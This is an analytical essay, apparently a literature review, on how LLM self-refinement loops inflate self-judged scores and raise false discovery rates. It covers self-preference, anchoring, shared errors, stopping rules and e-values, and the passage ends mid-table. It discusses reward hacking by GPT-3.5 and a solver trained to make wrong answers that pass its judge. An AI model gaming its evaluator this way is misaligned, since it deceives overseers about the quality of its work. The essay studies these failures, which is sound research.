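*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied a loop that kept every revision, so selection on a noisy score couldn't have inflated the results. The same model acted as author and judge for 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote the essay. Three human annotators rated each version using the same criteria, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay from one loop.

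With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The judge and the human annotators agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, human ratings levelled off after one round or fell. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but by less, and the annotators found that its essays improved.

Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay without seeing the earlier rounds. For GPT-3.5, these scores stayed close to the human ratings, even though the model and the essays hadn't changed. This is evidence against the idea that models overrate their own style. Having the earlier rounds in the judge's prompt seems to have mattered more than the style of the essay.

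Pan and colleagues studied that history by varying how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. When both saw the same number, GPT-3.5's scores diverged from the human ratings, more so with three shared rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap between GPT-3.5's scores and the human ratings was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that shared context leads author and judge to misread the criteria in the same way. The finding is suggestive, but each setting had only 23 essays, so a gap that isn't significant could still be real.

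Earlier rounds in the prompt can also make a judge stricter. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave it a previous score, which was a random number below the passing mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1. So a loop that shows the judge its earlier low scores could accept fewer revisions. The effect of shared context probably depends on whether it contains signs of progress or failure.

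### How much of self-preference is real

The most serious objection to this explanation is that much of the evidence for self-preference may be an artefact of experimental design. A model tends to prefer its own wrong answer on questions it can't solve, but it may also be unable to recognise anyone else's wrong answers to those questions.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this with a control. They took cases in which a judge had to choose between its own worse answer and another model's better one, then replaced the judge's answer with a similarly poor one from a third model. If the judge favours its own answers, it should choose its own poor answer more often than it chooses the replacement.

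For example, on a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 32.9% chance of winning on average and other models' wrong answers about 37.6%. If anything, it rated its own wrong answers slightly lower. Without the control, the 32.9% would have looked like self-preference.

Across reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The figure was 98.8% for mathematics, 82.6% for translation and 67.6% for truthfulness. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant, and larger models tended to have more self-preference left after the control. The conference's lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes 89.6% as a share of reported instances, which makes self-preference sound rarer than the paper found.

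The control is convincing, and it weakens the case that models have a special preference for their own text. It matters less for the FDR, because a judge that can't recognise wrong answers will accept them whoever wrote them, and a keep-if-better rule selects on this kind of noise. The experiments also don't test whether overrating grows with revision, because they compare a model's answer with another model's, whereas a refinement loop compares two drafts by the same model.

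Newer models also showed self-preference in a test with a similar control. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests to get the right answers. For each judge, they calculated the ratio of its FPR on its own code to its FPR on code from unrelated models. The ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the 12. It was 1.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 20 for GPT-5.

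GPT-5's ratio should be interpreted with care because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly. It probably wrongly passed very little of the other models' code, which would make the ratio's denominator small and the ratio large. The errors in its own code may also have been harder to spot because it writes better code. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the cases by how often all 12 judges got them right, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups, but 0 in the easiest. On a second benchmark, which tested whether models had followed simple instructions, the ratio was significantly above 1 for only two judges. The bias may also come from the judge repeating the misunderstanding that caused the error, rather than from a preference for its own style.

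Other comparisons suggest that models differ a lot in how favourably they judge their own outputs. In *RefusalBench* (2025), GPT-4o approved all of its own outputs, while other models approved 91.9% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 approved only 88.0% of its own outputs, while other models approved 96.7% of them. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three AI research agents review 117 papers. It found that some agents were more lenient than others towards all papers, and that this mattered more than favouring their own work.

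Leniency and self-preference are easy to confuse. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that a model may score its own outputs higher simply because they are better. Xu and colleagues account for this by measuring true quality, but their definition of self-bias still includes every kind of overrating. A judge whose scores vary little with quality will overrate bad text and underrate good text, whoever wrote it. That might be why GPT-4 overrated its own poor Yoruba translations and underrated those from a specialised translation system.

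There is fairly good evidence that models can overrate their revisions, but much weaker evidence that they do so because the text is in their own style. Noise, general leniency and shared context could each produce a similar rise in scores, and more than one may operate in the same loop.

### When an inflated score becomes a false acceptance

An inflated score can raise the FDR only when a rule uses it to accept a claim. The most common rule accepts a claim if its score is at least a fixed threshold c. Kapetanovic and colleagues used a threshold of 4 out of 5, and the research agents in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* revised their work for up to three rounds if its score fell below a set level.

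Suppose a judge scores true claims at 8 on average and false claims at 6, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and accepts any claim that scores at least 8. It accepts 50% of true claims and 2.3% of false ones. With equal numbers of both, the FDR is 4.4%. If refinement adds one point to every score without changing which claims are true, the judge accepts 84.1% of true claims and 15.9% of false ones, and the FDR rises to 15.9%. Accuracy also rises, from 74% to 84%. The FDR rises even though both groups gain the same amount, because the fixed threshold is easier to pass when every score is higher.

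Other rules would prevent this. If the system accepts only the top tenth of claims by score, adding a point to every score doesn't change which claims it accepts. Raising the threshold by one point would also cancel the inflation, but finding the right amount requires claims with known answers. Neither rule helps much if refinement inflates the scores of false claims more than those of true ones. Keeping the higher-scoring draft doesn't itself accept any claims, but it can select an overrated draft that is later judged against a threshold.

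In some tasks the score is already a verdict. In the word-list task, a model gives its text a 1 if it thinks every word is present and a 0 otherwise. Let b be the share of texts that are correct. Self-bias, B, is then the share the model accepts minus b. If B is positive, at least B/(b + B) of the accepted texts are wrong. For example, if 20% of the texts are correct but the model accepts 50%, at most 20 of every 50 accepted texts can be correct, so the FDR is at least 60%.

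The Yoruba translations received graded scores, but the averages are extreme enough to set a lower bound on the FDR. Suppose a translation was accepted if it scored above −5. After ten rounds, GPT-4 gave its translations an average score of −0.52, so at most about 10% can have scored −5 or less, and at least about 90% would have been accepted. The human average was −15.1 on a scale that stops at −25, so at most 47% can have deserved a score above −5. At least 47% of the accepted translations would therefore have been bad. The averages at round 0 are compatible with a wide range of FDRs, so we can't tell how much of this was due to refinement.

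## Second explanation: a second look by the same model adds little new evidence

A judge that doesn't overrate its own revisions can still fail to catch false claims. A second look helps only if it brings evidence the first lacked, and whatever misled a model the first time is likely to mislead it again.

### Two approvals and Bayes' rule

Suppose half of all claims are true, and a judge approves 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The judge is then four times as likely to approve a true claim as a false one. By Bayes' rule, one approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, which is an FDR of 20%. If a second judge has the same error rates and makes its errors independently of the first, its approval multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:1, and only 5.9% of the claims approved by both judges are false.

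Now suppose the second approval merely repeats the first. The same claims receive both approvals, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the FDR stays at 20%. A model that treats the approvals as independent will be 94% confident in these claims, though only 80% of them are true.

Partial repetition also removes much of the benefit. If half of the second verdicts copy the first and the rest are independent, a true claim gets both approvals 72% of the time and a false one 12% of the time. The odds are then 6 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 after a single approval and 16 to 1 after two independent approvals.

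*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a preprint without peer review, gives a formal version of this argument. It represents a model's weaknesses by a hidden variable Z, which marks the kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong. Let G be the model's answer, T whether that answer is correct, and S the score that the model gives the answer on review. The main result is

I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

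where I(T; S | G) is the amount of information the score adds about correctness once the answer is known. The review can't add more than one would learn from knowing whether the question falls in a blind spot. The same limit applies to any number of reviews taken together.

This result depends mainly on an assumption of conditional independence, which means that, given the answer and Z, the score has no further connection with whether the answer is correct. If a model rechecks its calculation and finds an error, its score depends on that error and not just on the type of question, so the assumption fails even without an outside tool. The preprint acknowledges that the assumption can fail and limits its negative conclusions to cases where the reviewer shares the generator's blind spots.

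The preprint's result doesn't support its further claim that many approvals together carry no more information than a single one. Reviews can reveal at most the information in Z, and one review may reveal only part of it. If each review gives a noisy sign of whether the question falls in a blind spot, ten reviews together will reveal more than one does.

The preprint reports no controlled experiments, so it can't tell us how often real models repeat their errors.

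### Anchoring and committing to an answer first

A model may repeat an error because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because the earlier answer influences it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If anchoring is the problem, the same model should do better when it generates its own answer before using the one under review.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, using a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as both solver and judge. With its usual reasoning switched off, the solver got only about 20% of the problems right. Zhou then trained the solver to prefer answers that the judge had accepted. This raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94% without improving accuracy. The FDR, calculated from the published rates, rose from about 72% to 79%. That rise came from training rather than refinement, but the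 training produced wrong answers that usually passed review, which makes them a hard test for a judge.

Zhou gave the judge two different instructions on 128 of the problems. The first required the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring the answer, and to reject the answer if uncertain. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The second required it to write "My answer:" and its own result before making any comparison, and to accept only answers that matched that result. The FPR fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the solver's answer.

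Only about 90 of the 128 answers were wrong, so 1.2% is roughly one false acceptance. Firmer evidence comes from a larger test, in which the judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the solver's answers. Its FPR was again about 1%, and it accepted 97% of the correct answers.

Zhou explains the low rate with a bound. A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its FPR can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of them as a judge, which limits the FPR to about 7%. An FPR of 71.9% therefore means the judge wasn't comparing the solver's answer with its own independent answer.

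There is no such limit for a judge that simply scores the answer in front of it. For these judges, Zhou measures the gap between the share of answers accepted and the share that are correct, and states that the gap is at most 1 − accuracy. With b as the share of correct answers, the gap is

bt + (1 − b)f − b = (1 − b)f − b(1 − t) ≤ 1 − b

This is just arithmetic, because a judge can't wrongly accept more answers than there are wrong ones. But it shows that a judge can do the most damage when the solver's accuracy is low. With accuracy near 20%, the gap reached 0.735 out of a possible 0.791. When the solver could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was 0.086 out of a possible 0.164.

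I think the fall from 71.9% to 1.2% overstates what committing first would achieve in ordinary self-refinement. The same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only 20% as a solver, presumably because only the solver had its reasoning switched off. In most loops, the model reasons as much when drafting as when reviewing. If it got a problem wrong despite reasoning about it, its next attempt is much more likely to be wrong too.

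Part of the fall may also come from the format of the judge's output. The standard prompt asked for a short record with the score before the explanation. If the instruction to solve the problem first kept this format, as Zhou's description suggests, the judge may have given its score without working anything out. The benefit of committing first would then come partly from writing down a solution, not only from avoiding the anchor.

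A judge must also be able to solve the task. In a test on programming problems, the judge selected from 16 programs per problem, and Zhou compared its approval rate for the selected programs with the share that really worked. Committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. (*Do Before You Judge* (2025) had earlier proposed a similar approach, which uses the model's own answer as a guide for judging.)

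Using several models doesn't remove shared errors either. Zhou had judges from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, review the trained solver's wrong answers. The three judges unanimously accepted 55% of them, compared with the 47% expected if their errors had been independent. The solver's training had made these answers unusually convincing, but judges also shared errors on programs from a model without that training. Two Qwen judges and one Gemma judge unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the share expected if their errors had been independent.

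### Hiding the draft from the checker

An earlier method was also meant to keep a draft from influencing its own review. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model draft an answer, write questions to check it, answer those questions and then revise the draft. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and the revised list omitted her.

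The experiments used Llama 65B, a very old model, and compared three versions of the check. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered its questions in a single prompt that contained the draft. In the two-step version, it answered the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version also left out the draft, and put each question in its own prompt so that the answers couldn't influence one another.

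The table gives the results for 56 questions that asked for people of a certain profession born in a certain city. Here the FDR is the share of listed names that were wrong.

| Version | Correct names per question | Wrong names per question | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.59 | 2.95 | 83% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 71% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 64% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 68% |

Hiding the draft lowered the FDR further, from 71% in the joint version to 64% in the two-step version, as one would expect if the draft acts as an anchor. But the evidence for this is weak. The joint version listed only about 78 names in total and the two-step version about 59, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On a harder set of list questions, the FDR was 85% for the joint version, 79% for two-step and 78% for factored. On 418 short-answer questions, the joint and factored versions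 had the same precision.

Checking itself had the larger effect. Even with the draft in view, the joint version removed two thirds of the wrong names, though it also removed about a third of the correct ones. One likely reason is that the checking questions differed from the original task. Recalling where a particular person was born is easier than listing people born in a particular city, so a model can get new evidence from itself by answering a different question. It loses that advantage in a loop where the only prompt is "Is this right?"

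### How often a second look changes anything

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often continue after reaching a first result. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied this in eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find each answer in the working, and called the text between one answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections ended in the same answer as before. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer into a right one.

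These figures make reflection look worse than it is, because many of the earlier answers were already right and needed no change. A more informative measure is how often a model follows a wrong answer with a right one. Kang and colleagues found that two small models they had trained on reasoning from a stronger model did this only 4% to 6% of the time. Adding more examples of successful corrections to the training data didn't raise the rate.

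Still, reflection added some evidence, raising accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points across the eight models. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first detected answer, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continued reasoning therefore seems to have removed about a fifth of the errors, although the detector may sometimes have stopped the model too early. If we count every final answer as accepted, reflection lowered the FDR slightly. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gives a more pessimistic picture of self-correction, reporting that a reasoning model's final answer is likely to be wrong when its first step is wrong.

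Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models can recognise their better answers. Each model generated several answers to a question and then chose the one it judged best. In 54 of 56 experiments, covering mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions, the chosen answer didn't score significantly higher than one picked at random.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The test treated "no improvement" as the default, so a small real improvement could fail to reach significance. LLaMA-2 70B's gain of 2.2 percentage points on GSM8K, for example, wasn't significant. There were also large losses, such as LLaMA-2 7B's fall from 37.1% to 20.2% on general knowledge questions. The models are all old now, and the results mainly show that the weaker ones couldn't judge their own answers reliably.

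### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

A model may also have the knowledge to correct an error but not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In a very simple case, the question was 1 + 1 and the error was "The answer is 3." The model corrected the error when it came from the user, but stopped without correcting it when it appeared in the model's own reply.

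Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is its relative loss of accuracy after its own errors compared with a user's. If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error and 30% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 50%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, which *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* incorrectly describes as a failure rate.

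Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without indicating what was wrong, showing that the models could correct more errors than they did. Tsui traces the problem to training data, since ordinary examples rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Models trained on long reasoning, which contains many such corrections, had a small or negative blind spot. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to current reasoning models.

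The result is also only indirect evidence about self-refinement. In Tsui's test of the model's own errors, the model continued its reply without being asked to check it. A refinement loop usually puts the draft in a new prompt and asks for criticism, which is closer to Tsui's condition with the user's error.

Tsui had also inserted most of the errors in the benchmark. When models had made an error themselves and left it uncorrected, presenting it as the user's led to a correction in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many of these errors the models could have caught, but the models still usually missed their own errors when the errors seemed to come from someone else. This fits the control by Roytburg and colleagues, which accounted for most apparent self-preference. Changing the apparent author may help a model catch a few more errors, but it can't supply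 knowledge that the model lacks.

### Beliefs that drift in a predictable direction

If a second look adds little evidence, confidence shouldn't change much either. More precisely, a rational belief shouldn't drift in a direction that one could predict from its starting point. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim and expects further thought to make them 80% sure should be 80% sure already. New evidence can move the belief up or down, but the expected change is zero. Statisticians call this the martingale property:

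E[Δb | b_prior = p] = 0

where b_prior is the starting belief and Δb is the change in it. (In this test, b stands for a belief, not the base rate.)

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models forecast events, considered contested opinions from an online forum and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read their reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted the line

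Δb = β₀ + β₁ b_prior + ε

where ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score is the slope β₁. A positive score means that claims a model already favoured gained more support, or lost less, than claims it doubted.

The score was positive in 51 of 54 setups in which a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. At the forecast average, a belief starting at 80% would gain about 2 percentage points per step relative to one starting at 30%, a small effect that can add up over a long chain of reasoning. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely changed the overall average, from 0.075 to 0.072.

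Measurement noise is unlikely to explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o rated a starting belief too high by chance, the next rating would tend to be lower, which would reduce the score. But a positive score could mean either that the final belief was too extreme or that the model expressed itself too cautiously at the start.

The forecasts provide some evidence that the drift reduced accuracy. Setups with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, which measure the squared error of a probability forecast. This correlation across setups doesn't prove that the drift caused the errors, and He and colleagues did not establish the same link for conference papers. In forecasting debates between two copies of a model, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none was significantly different from zero. So predictable drift is common but not inevitable when a model reconsiders a question.

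### Why repeated errors don't raise the false discovery rate by themselves

Shared errors can explain why false claims survive criticism and why a model becomes more confident in them, but not why it would accept more false claims than before. If the second verdict repeats the first, t and f stay the same, and so does the FDR in a fixed-claim loop. Predictable drift doesn't explain a rise in false acceptances either, because it can strengthen rejections as well as acceptances.

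Rising confidence, like an inflated score, can raise the FDR when acceptance depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% confidence. After the first look, 110 claims have odds of 10 to 1 of being true, another 100 have odds of 4 to 1, and the model's confidence matches those odds. It accepts only the first group, in which 10 claims are false, so the FDR is 9.1%. The model then reviews the claims and repeats its earlier verdicts, but it treats each approval as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four. Its confidence in the other 100 claims rises from 80% to 94%, so it accepts those too. Of the 210 accepted claims, 30 are false, so the FDR is now 14.3%.

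Without a fixed threshold, the extra false acceptances must have another cause, such as the model's preference for its own style or a loop that repeats until the critic approves. Shared errors alone can't explain the rise that *Propose, Critique, Falsify* reports, though they could explain why further criticism failed to prevent it.

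## Third explanation: looping until the critic approves gives false claims more chances

Many refinement loops stop as soon as the critic approves, so a rejected claim gets another chance but an approved claim is never rechecked. A reasonably good judge rejects mostly false claims, so they get most of the extra chances. This can raise the FDR even if the judge is no more lenient in the last round than in the first.

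### One approval is enough

Suppose a fixed-claim loop accepts a claim once the judge has approved it in any of k rounds. In each round, the judge approves a false claim with probability f and a true one with probability t. Assume for now that the rounds are independent, which means that once we know whether a claim is true, earlier verdicts on it tell us nothing about later ones. A false claim fails all k rounds with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chances of at least one approval are

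F_k = 1 − (1 − f)^k for a false claim

T_k = 1 − (1 − t)^k for a true claim

The table follows 1,000 claims, half of them true, through five rounds with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2.

| Round | True claims newly accepted | False claims newly accepted | FDR so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 27% |
| 3 | 16 | 64 | 33% |
| 4 | 3 | 51 | 37% |
| 5 | 1 | 41 | 40% |

The FDR doubles although the judge hasn't changed. Nearly all the true claims pass in the first two rounds, so the claims left for later rounds are mostly false. Of the claims that first pass in round 5, more than 98% are false. With enough rounds the loop would accept everything, and the FDR would approach 1 − b, which is 50% here.

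The direction of the change doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The FDR depends on the judge only through F_k/T_k, and

F_k / T_k = (f / t) × (n_F / n_T)

where n_F and n_T are the average numbers of rounds that false and true claims go through before the judge approves them or the loop ends. In the example, false claims get 3.36 rounds on average and true claims get 1.25. As long as the judge approves false claims less often than true ones, false claims get more rounds, and the FDR rises.

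Requiring an approval in every round has the opposite effect. All five rounds would approve about 164 of the 500 true claims and, on average, 0.16 of the 500 false ones. The FDR falls to about 0.1%, but only a third of the true claims are approved. A loop that always runs five rounds and counts only the last verdict has the same FDR as a single check. The FDR therefore depends on how the loop combines its verdicts as well as on how many rounds it runs.

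### What happens when verdicts repeat

Independence is a strong assumption. If every later verdict on a claim matches the first, five rounds give the same result as one, so the FDR stays at 20% whether a claim needs one approval or five. If the verdicts repeat for a random half of the claims and are independent for the rest, the FDR is about 33% when one approval is enough and 15% when the critic must approve in all five rounds.

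The third explanation conflicts with the second. Shared errors let a false claim pass a second check, but a judge that always gives the same verdict on a claim will never approve a false one it has rejected. Extra rounds lead to the most false approvals when the judge's verdicts on the same claim vary.

Verdicts from real judges fall somewhere in between. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) models this by giving each answer its own probability of approval, q. Over many rounds, a loop that stops at the first approval accepts every answer with q above 0. A majority vote accepts those with q above one half, and a rule that requires unanimity accepts only those with q equal to 1.

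Iyengar estimated q from the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers written by Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers and 93.1% of the correct ones. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so q was already high for them and extra rounds could make little difference. Looping would matter more for the wrong answers that divided the judges, because it would eventually let them through.

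Iyengar tested majority votes, but not a loop that stops at the first approval. A majority vote raises the FDR when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. On MATH-500, taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.052 and that of correct answers by 1.026, which raised the FDR very slightly. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%. Repeated judging can therefore lower the FDR if rejections count as well as approvals.

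### Fresh drafts and hard tasks

The calculation changes when each round produces a new draft, as in a revised-claim loop. Suppose every draft for a task has the same chance p of being correct, regardless of earlier drafts, and the judge evaluates each draft once. The FDR among accepted drafts is the same in every round, and is given by the usual formula with p in place of b. Iyengar proves the equivalent result for a system that draws many answers and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts. More drafts make the system more likely to submit something, but they don't change the chance that the submitted answer is correct.

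However, the FDR rises again across a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose that drafts are correct 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, with the same judge as before. The FDR is 2.7% on the easy tasks and 69% on the hard ones in every round. After one round, the loop has accepted a draft for half of all tasks, mostly easy ones, and the overall FDR is 20%. After five rounds, it has accepted a draft for 89% of tasks, and the FDR is 32%. The share of tasks with a correct accepted draft also rises, from 40% to 61%. Whether the extra rounds are worthwhile depends on how harmful a false acceptance is.

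*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern in code. Models wrote 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and a simulated loop stopped at the first program that passed the original tests. A larger set of hidden tests then checked whether that program worked. The false positive rate rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early and later attempts were on the harder ones. The rate rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama models, a difference that Stroebl and colleagues could not explain.

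They also scored each correct program as 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false positive. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves.

This experiment used only new attempts and fixed tests, without a critic or revision. In a refinement loop, p can also change from round to round. If good criticism raises p fast enough, the FDR can fall even as the share of hard tasks grows.

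### GPT-4 as planner and verifier

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) gives an early and clear example of this stopping rule. The task was Blocksworld, a standard planning problem of rearranging stacks of blocks one move at a time. GPT-4 wrote a plan and then, under a separate prompt, acted as the verifier. If the verifier rejected the plan, its criticism went back to the planner. The loop stopped when the verifier approved or after 15 rounds. VAL, a program that checks plans exactly, then determined which final plans were valid.

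Of the 100 final plans, 55 were valid and 45 were not. GPT-4 approved 54 of the valid plans and 38 of the invalid ones, so 38 of its 92 approved plans were wrong, an FDR of 41%. Accepting every final plan would have given an FDR of 45%.

The FPR of 84% may overstate how often the verifier approved invalid plans, because it covers only final plans. Whenever GPT-4 rejected an invalid plan before the last round, the loop replaced the plan, so the correct rejection wasn't counted. Without the limit of 15 rounds, the loop would have ended only on approved plans, and any verifier that approved even one invalid plan would have had an FPR of 100%.

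GPT-4 averaged 3.48 rounds per problem, so it gave about 348 verdicts, of which 92 were approvals and 256 were rejections. If almost all the rejections were correct, it approved only about 13% of the invalid plans, but the loop gave it several chances to approve one on each problem.

Even so, the result doesn't show that the loop raised the FDR. With one attempt and no critic, 60 of 100 plans were wrong, so the loop's approved plans were wrong less often than unchecked first plans. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that this gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the critic.

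A fairer comparison would be with a system that checks each first plan once and discards the rejected ones. Its FDR would have been below 41% if GPT-4 approved valid first plans more than about 2.1 times as often as invalid ones. With a constant FPR of 13% and TPR of 98%, the FDR would have been about 17%. But Valmeekam and colleagues scored GPT-4's verdicts only on final plans, so we can't tell whether the loop raised the FDR from 17% to 41% or lowered it from a higher rate.

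When VAL replaced GPT-4 as the verifier, the number of valid final plans rose to 88 out of 100. An exact checker has f = 0, so 1 − (1 − f)^k is also 0 and extra rounds can't produce false acceptances. In a smaller test with 50 problems, a loop with VAL produced 37 valid plans even when the feedback was only that the plan was invalid, and 43 when it also included the first error. Much of the benefit seems to have come from more attempts and a reliable signal to stop.

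### Approval in the logic-program loop

*LLMs as ASP Programmers* gives more recent figures for a similar loop. A model writes a logic program and a solver runs it. The model then reads the output and either revises the program or approves it, with at most ten revisions. The solver supplies outside information, but the model alone decides when to stop.

Revision raised every model's accuracy. The table also gives the number of outputs each model passed, out of 1,000 problems, and the share of those outputs that were wrong.

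| Model | Accuracy without revision | Accuracy with revision | Outputs passed | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 93.9% | 989 | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.1% | 86.9% | 982 | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 36.6% | 82.3% | 958 | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 81.9% | 938 | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.5% | 45.0% | 667 | 37.3% |

*LLMs as ASP Programmers* takes the last column to mean that stronger models are more reliable verifiers. The figures don't really support that, because the stronger models had fewer wrong outputs to pass. Weighting the published accuracies by the number of problems in each benchmark gives about 52 wrong final outputs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed 50 of them. DeepSeek V3 had about 511 and passed 249. These estimates assume both sets of figures come from comparable runs. So the FPR on final outputs was about 95% for the best model and 49% for the worst,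 the reverse of the order for the FDR.

This reversal doesn't show that DeepSeek V3 is the better judge either. Some of its programs never ran or never produced a solution, so in those cases it had nothing plausible to approve. As with the Blocksworld plans, the count also leaves out wrong outputs that a model rejected and then replaced. Gemini 2.5 Pro's FDR is low mostly because its programs were good.

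Revision also changed the kinds of error. For the four reasoning models on three sets of puzzles, it cut the number of programs that failed to compile from 360 to 18. The number that ran but gave a wrong answer rose slightly, from 117 to 127. Programs that run but give wrong answers are the most likely to be approved, because nothing in the solver's output marks them as failures.

But the number of correct programs rose much more. If each of the four models attempted all 300 puzzles, then among programs that produced an answer, the share that were wrong fell from about 17% to 12%. This is only a rough substitute for an FDR before and after revision, but it suggests that the loop improved the programs enough to outweigh the extra chances for false approval.

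### How e-values allow repeated looks

Statisticians face the same problem when they test a hypothesis several times. If there is no effect, a valid test has a 10% chance of a p-value below 0.1. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one such p-value is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. An e-value avoids this problem. It is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against that hypothesis.

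The earlier judge's verdicts can provide e-values if its error rates are known. The null hypothesis is that the claim is false. Each approval multiplies the evidence by t/f = 4, and each rejection multiplies it by (1 − t)/(1 − f) = 1/4. For a false claim, the average factor is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1.

Let e_i be the e-value from test i, and let W_i be the product of the first i e-values, starting from W_0 = 1. If each new e-value has an average of at most 1 given everything that came before, then

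E[W_i | earlier results] = W_(i−1) × E[e_i | earlier results] ≤ W_(i−1)

The product works like a gambler's money in a game with fair or unfavourable odds. The gambler may decide after each bet whether to leave, but no such plan can make the expected final amount larger than the starting amount. This is the optional stopping theorem, and it means that the product still has an average of at most 1 at whatever test, τ, the analyst decides to stop. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can't reach 10 more than 10% of the time, or the average would be too high. In general, by Markov's inequality,

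P(W_τ ≥ 1/α) ≤ α

So a system can check the product after every test, accept the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, and still have an FPR of at most α.

For the judge in the example, a threshold of 10 means that approvals must outnumber rejections by two, which brings the product to 16. Within five rounds, this rule accepts 84% of true claims and 5.3% of false ones, for an FDR of 5.9%. Even with unlimited rounds, it accepts only one false claim in 16. Stopping at the first approval gave an FDR of 40% because earlier rejections didn't count.

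#### The ZAP70 example

POPPER, the system by Huang and colleagues, uses e-values from data instead of verdicts. It converts each p-value with the formula

e = κp^(κ−1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The published example fits κ = 1/2, which gives e = 1/(2√p). It concerns the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, with α = 0.1 and therefore a threshold of 10.

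| Test | p-value | e-value (calculated) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein interact with proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
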